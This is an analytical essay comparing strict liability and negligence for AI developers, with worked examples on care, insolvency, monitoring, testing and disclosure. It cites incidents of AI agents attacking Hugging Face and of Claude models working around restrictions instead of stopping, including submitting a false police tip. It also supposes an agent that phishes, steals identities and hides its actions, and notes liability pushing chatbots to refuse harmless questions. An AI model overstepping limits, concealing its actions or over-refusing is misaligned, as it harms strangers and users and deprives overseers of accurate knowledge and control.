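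Under strict liability, the firm pays for all the harm, so its costs are the same as society's. Those costs are $20,000 with no barrier, $16,000 with one and $16,500 with two, so the firm builds one.

Suppose a court applying negligence treats one barrier as reasonable care. A firm with no barrier still expects to pay $20,000. A firm with one barrier pays $1,000 for it and nothing for accidents. A second barrier would gain it nothing, so under negligence the firm also builds one.

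The same reasoning works for any company if the court sets the standard at x*. A company that meets the standard pays only x*. A company that spends less pays x + p(x)H, which is at least x* + p(x*)H because x* minimizes that sum. Spending less than the standard therefore costs a company more than meeting it.

The two rules still differ in who pays for the accidents that care does not prevent. In the blasting example, the firm pays the remaining $15,000 under strict liability, and its neighbours bear it under negligence. If negligence law worked perfectly, every firm would meet the standard of care, so no victim would win a case.

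Courts also need to know less under strict liability, where they must measure the harm and establish who caused it. Under negligence, they must also work out how much care would have been best and how much the company took. Shavell points out that courts cannot easily assess some precautions. A construction firm might keep an old crane because nobody could easily prove that it needed a new one. An AI developer makes many similar choices, such as how closely its staff read an agent's logs or how long they spend investigating odd behaviour that no standard test covers. Strict liability gives it a reason to take such precautions even if no court would examine them.

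### How much of the activity

Care determines how dangerous each use of a model is, but the total harm also depends on how often people use it, which economists call the activity level. In Shavell's example, driving carefully costs a driver $50 per trip, and each trip still causes $70 of expected harm to other people. A trip is worth making only if the driver values it at more than $120. Under strict liability she bears the full $120, but under negligence a careful driver owes nothing for accidents and bears only the $50. If she values the trip at $80, she will make it under negligence, and society will be $40 worse off.

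In the mathematical version, a company carries out its activity z times and gains a total benefit of b(z). The best outcome maximises b(z) − z(x + p(x)H), so the company should continue until the benefit of one more round falls to x* + p(x*)H. A strictly liable company does this, but under negligence it continues until the benefit falls to x*. The difference, p(x*)H, is the harm that remains after the company has taken the best level of care. Shavell (1980) first drew this distinction in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, leaving aside legal costs and attitudes to risk.

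When a company sells to the public, the liability rule affects its customers through the price. Suppose a task performed by an AI agent costs $1 in computing and 10 cents in care, and causes 30 cents of expected harm to strangers. In a competitive market, the developer would charge $1.40 under strict liability and $1.10 under negligence. A customer who values the task at $1.20 would buy it only under negligence, even though the task costs society $1.40.

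The market gives customers some protection because they pay less for a product they know is dangerous. Shavell shows that if customers knew the exact risk of each company's product, companies would take the right care without any liability. If customers underestimate the risk, they buy too much unless strict liability adds the expected harm to the price. Few chatbot users can measure its risks. People who aren't customers are in a worse position because they have no business to withdraw, as Weil (2025) observes in *The Case for AI Liability*.

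Strict liability has a corresponding weakness, because it can make victims less careful. A company that expects compensation for every break-in has less reason to spend money on its own security. Courts can refuse compensation to a victim who was obviously careless, but they will miss subtler lapses. Shavell thinks victims' behaviour usually matters less than that of the people who endanger them, mainly because nobody wants to be injured, whatever the compensation. He accepts that this argument does not apply when the only danger is to property. Attacks like the one on Hugging Face mostly cause financial loss, so the case for strict liability is weaker for hacking than for physical injuries.

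The choice of rule also depends on how much danger remains after reasonable care. If care removes almost all the danger, the activity level hardly matters and negligence works about as well as strict liability. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (Henderson, 2026) opposes applying strict liability to every AI harm, partly because an AI-enabled treadmill is much less risky than an AI demolition robot. Shavell's model supports that point, since it justifies strict liability for the robot but not for the treadmill.

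American courts also require an activity to be uncommon before they impose strict liability. Shavell found no other country with this requirement, and he considers it a mistake. If driving is as dangerous to cyclists as keeping poisonous snakes is to neighbours, exempting millions of drivers does far more damage than exempting a few snake owners. Ramakrishnan expects courts to find it harder to call frontier models abnormally dangerous as more companies build them, but by Shavell's reasoning, the spread of these models would make strict liability more useful.

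### Can negligence restrain the decision to build?

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether negligence law ignores the activity level. Weil points out that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to treat AI developers the same way, asking whether they used well-established safety techniques rather than whether they should have built the system at all.

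In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines a developer that carries out all the standard training and testing before releasing a model. Someone then gets around the safeguards and uses the model for a huge internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably not be held liable, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

In another of his examples, a user asks an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done, so even a careful user would not notice or prevent it. To prove negligence, the victims would have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, and such a precaution may not exist. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, would make the developer liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it. The rule would apply only if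 neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen the conduct.

Ramakrishnan's answer, that releasing a model can itself be careless, depends partly on how one describes the decision to release. A developer that releases a model it cannot make safe has done too much of a dangerous activity, but it has also been careless about what it releases. Under California's standard instructions, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and they may never hear that economists distinguish between these two faults.

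He concedes that courts don't scrutinise every choice. Few judges would let a jury penalise a truck driver for choosing a prettier but longer route to the shop, even though the extra miles put pedestrians at risk. He says this is because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, whereas no social norm permits a company to release a potentially dangerous AI system because its behaviour is hard to predict.

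Ramakrishnan has the better argument about the release of a plainly dangerous model. But activity levels are mostly a matter of degree. A jury could decide that OpenAI should not have tested its agents' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The jury would struggle to decide how many such tests the company should run in a year, or whether a model with a small known fault should serve ten million people or a hundred million. A strictly liable company would have to weigh the expected harm each time it expanded. The social norm could also change. Once releasing new AI models is routine, courts may become as tolerant of them as they are of cars.

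### Who receives the benefits?

A developer that pays for all the harm its models do receives only part of the benefit they create. Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful objection to strict liability, especially for general-purpose models. He gives the example of a chatbot that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask benefit, but the developer may earn little from each answer. If it had to pay whenever someone used the information to harm themselves, it might train the model to refuse far too often. It might also prefer business customers to the general public, some of whom have mental health problems.

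Under negligence, the developer would pay only if providing the information had been unjustified, so its interests would match society's. Ramakrishnan adds that liability, including strict product liability, has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market or reduced their production.

Weil replies that if the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to continue at roughly the same pace and pay for the harm through higher prices. This is a good answer for benefits that customers pay for, but it leaves out benefits to people who pay nothing.

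Shavell's solution for activities that benefit people who do not pay for them is to combine strict liability with a subsidy. Suppose that each blasting job causes $5,000 of expected harm and brings $1,000 of benefits to such people. The firm should face a net charge of $4,000, which strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy achieves. Strict liability alone charges the firm $5,000, and negligence charges it nothing if it is careful.

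If no subsidy is available, the choice depends on how large the outside benefits are. In this example, strict liability comes closer to the right charge if they are below $2,500, half the expected harm, and negligence comes closer if they are above that. The outside benefits of a free chatbot that gives millions of people useful medical information could easily exceed half its expected harm, though nobody has a reliable way to measure them.

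Ramakrishnan doubts that governments could subsidise AI precisely enough. Even a developer with a large general grant would lose money whenever a risky but useful reply led to a successful claim, so it would still have a reason to block such replies. The government would instead have to reward particular capabilities in particular circumstances, which would take great expertise and is unlikely to happen soon.

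This is a convincing objection to strict liability for information that most people use well. It is weaker when an agent defrauds or hacks a stranger, because the public loses nothing useful when a developer suppresses such behaviour. Ramakrishnan himself accepts that carefully drafted strict liability for clear malfunctions would largely avoid the problem. OpenAI's agents clearly malfunctioned when they attacked Hugging Face, so outside benefits would be a weak reason to excuse the company.

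### When the developer cannot pay

In Shavell's basic model, a company can pay for all the harm it causes. A company that cannot is judgment-proof, and it has no financial reason to care about losses beyond its own assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in either of two ways. Each carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion with one release and $5 trillion with the other, which is also more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it would choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, it might choose the safer one, hoping that a jury would accept this as reasonable care.

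The argument can be tested on his second example, in which a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2 per cent risk of causing $200 billion of harm. The developer can reduce the risk to 1 per cent by spending $10 million, to 0.5 per cent by spending $50 million, or to 0.1 per cent by spending $200 million. For each safety regime, the table shows the total cost to society (safety spending plus expected harm) and to the developer (safety spending plus expected loss). The developer can lose no more than its $5 billion in assets, and the table assumes that safety spending does not come out of those assets. All costs are in millions of dollars.

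| Cost of safety regime | Remaining risk | Total cost to society | Developer's cost: strict liability | Developer's cost: negligence, $50 million standard | Developer's cost: negligence, $200 million standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1% | 2,010 | **60** | 60 | **60** |
| 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | **50** | 75 |
| 200 | 0.1% | **400** | 205 | 200 | 200 |

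Society would do best with the $200 million regime. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the $10 million one, because spending another $40 million would reduce its own expected loss by only $25 million. Negligence works better if courts treat the $50 million regime as reasonable care, because the developer can then avoid all liability by spending $50 million, which is less than the $60 million it would otherwise expect to pay. The extra $40 million in safety spending reduces expected harm to society by $1 billion.

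But if courts demand the $200 million regime, the developer goes back to spending $10 million and accepts the risk of bankruptcy. So a court that correctly required the best level of care would get less care than a court that required too little. In this example, a negligence rule cannot make the developer spend more than $60 million, because failing to meet the standard never costs it more than that.

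Ramakrishnan's figures support his claim that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the $50 million regime, but not his claim that it does the same for the $200 million one. If a jury would certainly condemn the $10 million regime, the developer would choose the $50 million one only if it expected at least a 60 per cent chance that the jury would accept it. Slightly better odds of escaping liability would therefore not be enough here, though he suggests in the trillion-dollar example that even these could be a significant incentive.

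So negligence reduces the insolvency problem without solving it. Shavell similarly concludes that, under negligence, a company that can pay for most of the harm may still meet the best standard of care, but one whose assets fall far enough short will not. With Ramakrishnan's figures, a developer would need about $30 billion in assets before negligence led it to meet the $200 million standard, and about $37.5 billion before strict liability led it to spend as much.

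Insolvency also removes most of strict liability's advantage in controlling the activity level. Suppose releasing the model would earn the developer $100 million before safety costs and liability, and would benefit nobody else. Society would be better off without the release, because its total cost would be $400 million even under the best regime. But the developer would release the model under either rule, because its own costs would be at most $60 million.

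Ramakrishnan also expects lawyers and compliance staff to have less influence over company decisions under strict liability. Under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that good testing and safeguards may save the company from ruin, an argument that is unavailable under strict liability. His reasoning is plausible for disasters that would bankrupt the company. For smaller harms, the lawyer could still argue under strict liability that fewer accidents would mean fewer payments.

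Critics of negligence do not claim that ordinary strict liability can deal with the largest disasters. Weil writes that once the harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no further financial reason to care how much worse it could be, so he would add punitive damages and compulsory insurance. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, which puts more emphasis on the risk liability poses to innovation, also concludes that liability does little to prevent such disasters, because managers tend to avoid thinking about extreme risks.

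### When the standard of care is uncertain

The case for negligence also depends on courts setting the right standard and applying it accurately. That will be difficult while experts disagree about which alignment methods work.

If a company knows that the standard of care is too low, it will do no more than meet it. Weil fears this result for AI, because current best practices may not make a powerful model safe. Shavell shows that if the standard is somewhat too high, the company will usually take the extra care to avoid liability. If it is far too high, the company will ignore it, choose the level of care that suits it best and pay for any accidents. A company that can pay in full then takes the right amount of care, as it would under strict liability.

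A vague standard can lead a developer to take too much care or too little. Suppose a developer with ample assets might cause $1 billion of harm and can choose between three testing programmes. Costs in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Cost of testing | Remaining risk | Total cost to society | Developer's cost if the standard is slightly uncertain | Developer's cost if verdicts are unrelated to care |
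|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 35 | 35 | **11** |
| 10 | 1% | **20** | 15 | 12 |
| 14 | 0.8% | 22 | **14** | 15.6 |

The $10 million programme is best for society. Suppose the standard is slightly uncertain, so that a jury would find the $5 million programme inadequate every time, the $10 million one half the time, and the $14 million one never. The developer would spend $14 million, because the last $4 million removes all its remaining liability. Shavell finds that companies tend to take too much care in this way when courts make only fairly small errors. For an AI developer, the excess care might mean needless tests or a chatbot that refuses harmless questions.

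The last column assumes that verdicts are unpredictable and that a jury would find the developer careless after one accident in five, whatever testing it had done. More care would then reduce accidents without improving the developer's chances in court. The developer would pay for only a fifth of the harm, so it would choose the $5 million programme.

Official or industry standards could make verdicts more predictable. Hyperdimensional suggests exempting companies from liability if they meet agreed best practices. This would reduce the pressure to take excessive care, but it would give companies little reason to do more than the practices required. Letting judges dismiss some claims early, as Ramakrishnan suggests, would also reduce the pressure, but it would protect some careless developers unless judges could accurately identify weak claims before trial.

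Under strict liability, courts don't have to judge whether the developer took enough care, but they can still misjudge the harm or its cause. If only one victim in five could trace the harm to the developer and win a claim, a strictly liable developer would face the costs in the last column and would also choose the $5 million programme. Courts could correct this by awarding five times the harm in each successful case, but they would have to know how many victims never sued.

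## Which rule rewards alignment research?

The economic comparison between strict liability and negligence assumed that a developer knows which precautions exist and roughly how well they work. Alignment researchers try to find better ones. A liability rule may lead companies to adopt known precautions but do little to make them look for new ones. It can also affect whether a company wants to find out how dangerous its models are.

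### Methods that no court knows about

Suppose a developer takes every precaution a court would expect, and its models still cause $100 million of harm to strangers each year. A research programme would cost $15 million and have a one in four chance of finding a training method that prevents $80 million of that harm. The expected saving is $20 million in the first year, so the research is worth doing. Under strict liability the developer would fund it, because it would otherwise pay for the harm. Under negligence the developer already owes nothing, so a better method would not reduce its liability.

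Successful alignment research could even cost the developer money under a negligence rule. Once others know that a new method works, a court may treat it as part of reasonable care, and the developer would then have to use it or risk liability.

Act-based liability avoids this problem because it doesn't require a judge or regulator to know anything about the method. If an odd change to the training data makes agents cheat less, a strictly liable developer saves money once the accidents stop, even if no expert can explain the change to a jury. The Future of Life Institute argues that strict liability would give developers a powerful reason to make models safe before releasing them.

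Economic models of robots mostly support this argument. *Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) models a manufacturer that can invest in making self-driving cars safer, and finds that strict liability for both manufacturers and human drivers led to more efficient research spending than negligence did. *Liability for robots II* (2022) favours a rule under which the manufacturer pays for an accident unless the robot's operator or the victim was careless. This gives the manufacturer a reason to do research, while operators and potential victims still have reasons to take care. Rhode Island's bill on AI agents has a similar structure.

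But the result does not hold for every kind of innovation. *Innovation and diffusion in risky industries under liability law* examines technologies that change both the cost of precautions and the probability of an accident. It finds that the comparison depends on the type of innovation and on how the regulator behaves. A car crash is also easy to notice and trace to a particular car, while harm from AI often is not.

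Strict liability also leaves out much of the value of research, because a developer saves money only on the harm its own models would have caused. If it publishes a method that five rivals adopt, the rivals and their potential victims receive most of the benefit. Under either rule, the developer earns nothing from that benefit unless it can charge for the method.

Negligence works better for precautions that courts already recognise. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says negligence law can push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. He thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they regard AI as socially useful.

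*Torts v. Technology* (2016) defends American tort law partly because it lets innovative companies avoid ruinous liability for risks that nobody could have known about. This may help a company launch a new product, but it is a poor incentive for alignment research, because a company that isn't liable for such risks has less reason to find ways to detect them.

### The penalty for departing from custom

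A negligence rule can also discourage a company from using a better method it has already found, because courts treat a departure from industry practice as evidence of carelessness. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that this reliance on custom in effect taxes innovators and subsidises companies that copy conventional technology.

They imagine a doctor, Jane, who invents a way to stabilise the heads of people injured in car accidents. Her method permanently damages the spines of 2 per cent of patients, while the customary method injures 5 per cent and costs the same. Doctors who follow custom may defeat every claim, while those who use Jane's method may have to compensate every patient it injures. The table shows this extreme case for 1,000 patients, with an assumed cost of $1 million per injury.

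| Treatment | Patients injured | Doctors pay under custom-based negligence | Doctors pay under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customary | 50 | $0 | $50 million |
| Jane's | 20 | $20 million | $20 million |

An AI developer could be in Jane's position if it replaced the industry's usual safety training with a method that caused fewer accidents overall but some unfamiliar ones. After one of those accidents, the victim's lawyer could tell the jury that every other laboratory had used the usual method. Some states make this worse by excluding expert evidence outside the scientific consensus. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule could add to the problem, because a developer with an unconventional method might find it harder to rebut the inference that it was careless.

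Courts do not always defer to industry custom. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 ruling that a tugboat's owner was careless not to provide a working radio receiver, although most tugboats lacked one. A radio cost little compared with the cargo put at risk without it. That reasoning protects victims when a whole industry takes too few precautions. It could also protect an innovator, but only if she could persuade the jury that her method was safer.

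Alignment has few settled customs so far, which limits the harm of judging new methods against custom. Industry standards would make verdicts more predictable, but they would also give courts a custom to apply.

Parchomovsky and Stein suggest two reforms. Courts could compare costs and benefits directly instead of giving custom special weight, or they could give innovations the same status as customary methods. The second reform would require courts to reliably tell real improvements from bad ideas. For alignment methods, that may be what the experts disagree about.

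In *Innovative Negligence Rules*, Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni (2013) propose basing the standard of care mainly on how safe the result is rather than how much the company spends. Suppose a court treats $50 million of testing as reasonable care, and a developer discovers how to achieve the same safety for $10 million. The developer must still spend $50 million to be sure of escaping liability. If the court instead requires the risk of an accident to stay below 1 per cent, the developer can use the cheaper method and save $40 million, but it would still have no reason to reduce the risk much further.

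This works only if safety can be measured. A court could compare error rates for a tool that reads thousands of medical scans, much as Diamantis proposes to compare accident rates for cars. For a kind of escape that has happened only once, there would be no rates to compare, so the court would probably go back to examining the developer's effort.

Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni also conclude that strict liability is better when the party that causes the harm can adopt technology to reduce it, and negligence is better when the victim can. When AI agents hack an online platform, both parties can, since the developer can train its agents differently and the platform can improve its defences. When a chatbot encourages a child to harm himself, only the developer is likely to find a better technology, so the case for strict liability is stronger.

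### What recent models of AI add

Liability can also affect how much money a developer has for safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The supplier and the businesses can both pay for extra safety training, but each additional round prevents fewer accidents than the last. Without liability, the supplier may invest too little because it does not receive the full value of a safer model.

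If the law makes the supplier liable as well, the incentive to invest in safety depends on this product:

(1 − a − aₚ − w)(b + bₚ)

Here, w is the cost of running the model, a is the part of the businesses' other costs that safety training cannot remove, and b is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce. The supplier's new liability adds aₚ to a and bₚ to b. The liability therefore increases the amount safety training can save, but it also makes the whole market less profitable, which leaves less reason to invest.

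Suppose a + w = 0.4 and b = 0.01, so the product is 0.006 before the new liability. If most of the liability is for accidents that training can prevent, with aₚ = 0.05 and bₚ = 0.005, the product rises to about 0.008. If training can prevent few of the accidents, with aₚ = 0.3 and bₚ = 0.001, the product falls to about 0.003 and liability reduces investment in safety.

This is a reason to be cautious about strict liability for failures that no one knows how to prevent, even though new research is most valuable for those failures. The model does not settle the question, because it represents safety investment as buying more training of a known kind, not as searching for new methods. It also excludes catastrophic risks.

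Tsoy finds that moving existing liability from the businesses to the supplier changes neither side's investment, because the supplier recovers the cost through higher fees. This result assumes that the supplier bargains with each business over both fees and safety work. A developer with millions of small customers cannot do that, so moving liability could change investment in practice.

The best level of liability can also depend on how long a developer restricts access. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, considers AI that could help both attackers and defenders, and assumes the developer can keep attackers out for a time. A longer restriction can justify higher liability, because the incentives it creates can work while attackers are excluded. But a longer restriction also delays the benefits of wider access, so a shorter one with only partial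 liability may be better.

### When monitoring raises the penalty

A strictly liable company pays only for harm that someone detects and traces to it, so its own monitoring can increase what it pays. Jennifer Arlen, an American law professor, showed how in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). The expected penalty is the chance of a violation times the chance of detection times the fine. Monitoring prevents some violations, but it also makes the authorities more likely to learn about the rest.

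| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of detection | 20% | 60% |
| Fine | 100 | 100 |
| Expected penalty | 2 | 3 |

In this example, monitoring halves the number of violations but raises the expected penalty by half. A company that cared only about money would refuse to monitor even if monitoring cost nothing. A larger fine would not help. If the fine were 1,000, the expected penalty would be 20 without monitoring and 30 with it.

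The result depends on how many violations outsiders would detect anyway. If they detected 30 per cent without the company's help, its expected penalty would be 3 whether it monitored or not. Above that level, monitoring would reduce the penalty. Strict liability is therefore more likely to discourage monitoring of AI agents that act on distant computers than of self-driving cars, whose crashes are hard to hide. Hugging Face, for example, did not know at first whose models had entered its systems. The problem is greatest for agents that conceal what they do, which are also those that most need monitoring.

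Duty-based liability can reverse the incentive. Suppose the company owes the fine only if it failed to monitor. With a fine of 100, it expects to pay 2 if it does not monitor and nothing if it does, so it will spend up to 2 on monitoring. With a fine of 1,000, it will spend up to 20. A court would have to decide whether the monitoring was adequate, but that is easier than judging a training method. Another way to address the problem is to reduce penalties for companies that monitor and report.

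### Reasons not to test or keep records

Testing a model before release creates a similar difficulty. Wendy Wagner, another American law professor, described it in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). Someone who sues a chemical manufacturer must prove that its product made her ill. If the manufacturer has never studied the product's effects, she may have no way to prove it.

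Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers have the same reason to avoid tests. A test that reveals a dangerous tendency may help a victim prove that the model caused her injury. It may also show that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Regulators push the makers of chemicals, cars and consumer goods to investigate such dangers anyway. American state laws on frontier AI largely let developers choose how to test.

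Strict liability only partly removes this reason for ignorance. The victim no longer has to prove that the developer was careless, so evidence of carelessness matters less. But that evidence can still increase the damages, and evidence that the model caused the injury becomes more valuable to the victim. Careful testing also loses its value as a defence. Ramakrishnan concludes that strict liability makes the problem better in one respect and worse in another.

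A strictly liable developer still wants to know how to prevent harm, since it pays for the harm, but it has less reason to keep a record of what it learns. Its engineers might notice that a model deceives users and retrain it without writing a report. This would make the model safer, but other researchers would learn nothing from it.

In Chan's formal model in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (2026), developers of medical AI can design both the system's recommendations and the record on which their future liability depends. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that missing evidence is not neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logging. If courts held missing logs against the company that could have kept them, the company would gain less protection from deleting logs or never creating them.

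Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about documentation, which they argue reduces the liability of responsible developers. They cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry that found this benefit for operators with good records of their safety management. This is plausible for a company whose records show that it found a problem and fixed it. But a record of an ignored alert increases liability, and a company cannot be sure in advance which kind of record it will create.

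A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log what users do, but if it publishes the model's weights, victims of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan warns that the need to prove causation can therefore make publishing the weights more attractive to the developer, even though it is the more dangerous kind of release.

Suppose a model would cause $10 million of harm if the developer ran it on its own servers, and victims could trace 80 per cent of that harm. If the developer published the weights, the model would cause $30 million of harm, and victims could trace only 10 per cent of it. A strictly liable developer would expect to pay $8 million in the first case and $3 million in the second, so it would save money by publishing the weights, even though that would cause three times as much harm.

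Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing if it ran the model on its own servers with reasonable safeguards. If a jury would consider publishing the weights careless, the developer would expect to pay $3 million for publishing them, so it would keep the model on its servers. But the jury might decide that the benefits of an open model justified the risk, and then negligence would not discourage the release either.

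Negligence cases can also reveal information that a developer would rather keep private. In *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022), Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue that claimants who must prove carelessness have more reason to investigate how a company makes decisions. They may ask for test results and internal messages, or question the people who approved a release. Under strict liability, a claimant can often win without this evidence.

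Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that private lawsuits have helped bring about car recalls, and studies in which damage to a company's reputation deterred it more than the money it lost in court. Other laboratories could also learn from a lawsuit against an AI developer which safeguards had failed. However, most claims settle before a judgment, and employees who expect lawyers to read their messages may write less down. After an accident, negligence may therefore reveal more about a company's earlier decisions, but it may also make staff less candid beforehand.

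### Retraining the model or checking the user

Vicarious liability has a separate effect on research because it depends on whether the model itself behaved wrongly. Ramakrishnan considers a model that could help with serious hacking. The developer could retrain it to refuse when a user appears to have bad intentions, or could verify users' identities through separate software and human checks and give approved users a version that helps readily. He argues that vicarious liability gives the developer some reason to retrain the model even if the identity checks would prevent more misuse.

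Suppose retraining would leave ten harmful misuses a year. In eight of them, the user would deceive the model so well that a careful person would have helped too. A court would find the model careless in only the other two, so the developer would pay for two. Identity checks would leave four misuses, but the model would ignore obvious signs of bad intent in each, so the developer would pay for all four.

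| Safeguard | Harmful misuses | Developer pays under vicarious liability | Developer pays under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Identity checks | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Vicarious liability would favour retraining, even though retraining would allow six more misuses than the identity checks. Strict liability that covered misuse would favour the checks. Negligence would too, if the developer could show that the checks worked better, because a court would consider whether the developer's safeguards as a whole were reasonable. The distortion therefore comes from judging the model's conduct separately from the safeguards around it, not from act-based liability in general.

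Vicarious liability would encourage research into making a model's conduct look careful to a court, which isn't always the same as preventing harm. An alignment researcher might still welcome the extra money for retraining.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Some developers publish evidence that could hurt them in court. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

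In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

A lawyer suing Anthropic over a later incident could use much of this. The workarounds would make it harder for the company to claim that similar behaviour was unforeseeable, and the two-month delay could suggest that its monitoring was too slow. But the report also contains evidence of care, since Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. If it restored that access and another agent did damage, a court would want to know what had changed.

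Under strict liability, the disclosures would help victims identify the system responsible. But Anthropic described the impact as minimal, so it may have had little reason to fear compensation claims. A stronger test would be whether a company reports an expensive harm that nobody else has noticed.

Anthropic also had reasons to disclose that had little to do with the choice of liability rule. The Hugging Face breach had drawn attention to similar incidents, which probably made outsiders more likely to find them. On the day Anthropic published its report, the White House's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately. The case shows that the threat of liability does not always prevent disclosure, but not that companies will usually disclose what they find. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had disclosed only a minority of its losses of control.

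Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a developer pay damages on top of compensation if it caused harm that it had neither discovered nor disclosed. This might encourage monitoring, but a developer that expected nobody to trace the harm could still take the risk. He doubts that changes to liability alone can solve the problem, and argues that independent experts or officials must be able to check a developer's investigations before harm occurs.

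### How the rules affect five kinds of work

No liability rule does much to encourage interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings to explain its behaviour. Under strict liability, the research saves a developer money only if it leads to fewer accidents, which may take years. Under negligence, courts are unlikely to expect developers to do it while its methods remain experimental. The research could also expose a developer to more claims, because the opacity that Weil describes would no longer protect the developer. If a developer could explain exactly why its agent defrauded someone, the victim might use that explanation in court.

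Fixing a known fault is easier to encourage, because once a company knows about the fault, repeated harm is more predictable and harder to excuse. American federal courts also protect companies that make repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that the company was careless or its product defective. Many federal courts do not extend this protection to the investigation that led to the repair, so a developer may be more willing to patch a model than to write a frank report on why it failed.

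Liability can discourage remediation if the original harm was large enough to bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan points out that while the case is pending, the developer may take up risky new activities that could earn enough to save it. It has little to lose from causing a second disaster if the first will ruin it anyway. He thinks a negligence rule reduces this temptation, because the developer still has some chance of winning the case and further recklessness could turn the jury against it.

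The table compares the rules for a developer that can pay for the harm it causes.

| Kind of work | Strict liability | Negligence | Vicarious liability | Safety duty enforceable without harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Rewards any method that reduces traceable harm, even one no court knows | Rewards accepted methods; may penalise unusual ones | Favours retraining, sometimes over better safeguards | Little effect unless the duty sets a measurable safety target |
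| Interpretability | Rewards it only if it leads to fewer accidents | Little reward; findings may help claimants | Rewards it only if it helps correct the model's conduct | Rewards it only if the regulator requires or credits it |
| Pre-release testing | Rewards tests that help prevent harm, but results may prove causation | Rewards tests that courts expect; ignored warnings count against the developer | Rewards tests that reveal wrongful conduct by the model | Strong reward for required tests |
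| Monitoring | Rewards it if outsiders would detect most harm anyway; may discourage it otherwise | Strong reward if courts treat it as reasonable care | Same problem as strict liability | Strong reward if the regulator can inspect it |
| Remediation | Rewards fixes that prevent further traceable harm | Strong reward once the developer knows of a fault | Favours retraining over safeguards outside the model | Strong reward if the duty covers repair and reporting |

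## What happened in other fields under each kind of rule?

No study has measured how liability affects alignment work. The closest evidence comes from fields where the law has long rewarded companies for preventive programmes or made them pay for injuries. Researchers have asked whether the procedures that satisfy a court also prevent harm, and whether the threat of having to pay for injuries leads companies to do more research or to abandon a product.

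### Harassment law and the procedures it rewarded

In June 1998 the US Supreme Court decided *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, which set out when an employer is liable for a supervisor's sexual harassment. If the supervisor uses his position to sack or demote the employee, the employer is liable even if it took care to prevent harassment. Otherwise the employer can avoid liability by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered. Beth Ann Faragher, a lifeguard, won because the city had never given its harassment policy to staff at the beach.

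The defence gave employers a strong reason to keep complaint procedures and training, but both were already common. *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) reports that by 1998, 95 per cent of companies had complaint procedures and 74 per cent had training. The court in effect approved measures that employers had already chosen, before anyone had good evidence that they worked. The same could happen with AI if judges treat developers' current safety frameworks as the standard of care.

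Dobbin and Kalev tested whether the programmes reduced harassment. A 2002 survey had asked 805 private employers which programmes they had adopted since 1971, and they matched the answers to yearly government records of each workplace's staff by sex and race. They looked at women's share of management jobs, because harassment drives women out of their jobs and a programme that reduced it should raise that share. Complaints are a poor measure of harassment because training can increase them by teaching people to recognise it.

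| Programme | Workplaces where the main effects appeared | Women's share of management afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint procedure | Fewest women managers | Fell for black, Hispanic and Asian-American women |
| Training for managers | Fewest women managers | Rose by about 16% for white women |
| Training for managers | Most women managers | Rose by 14–16% for black, Hispanic and Asian-American women |
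| Training for all employees | Most women managers | Fell for white women |

Manager training covered how to notice signs of trouble and step in, while training for other employees mostly listed forbidden behaviour and treated them as suspects. Complaint procedures may have backfired because of retaliation, which 66 per cent of complainants reported in one survey of federal workers. Adding manager training to a complaint procedure did not improve the procedure's results.

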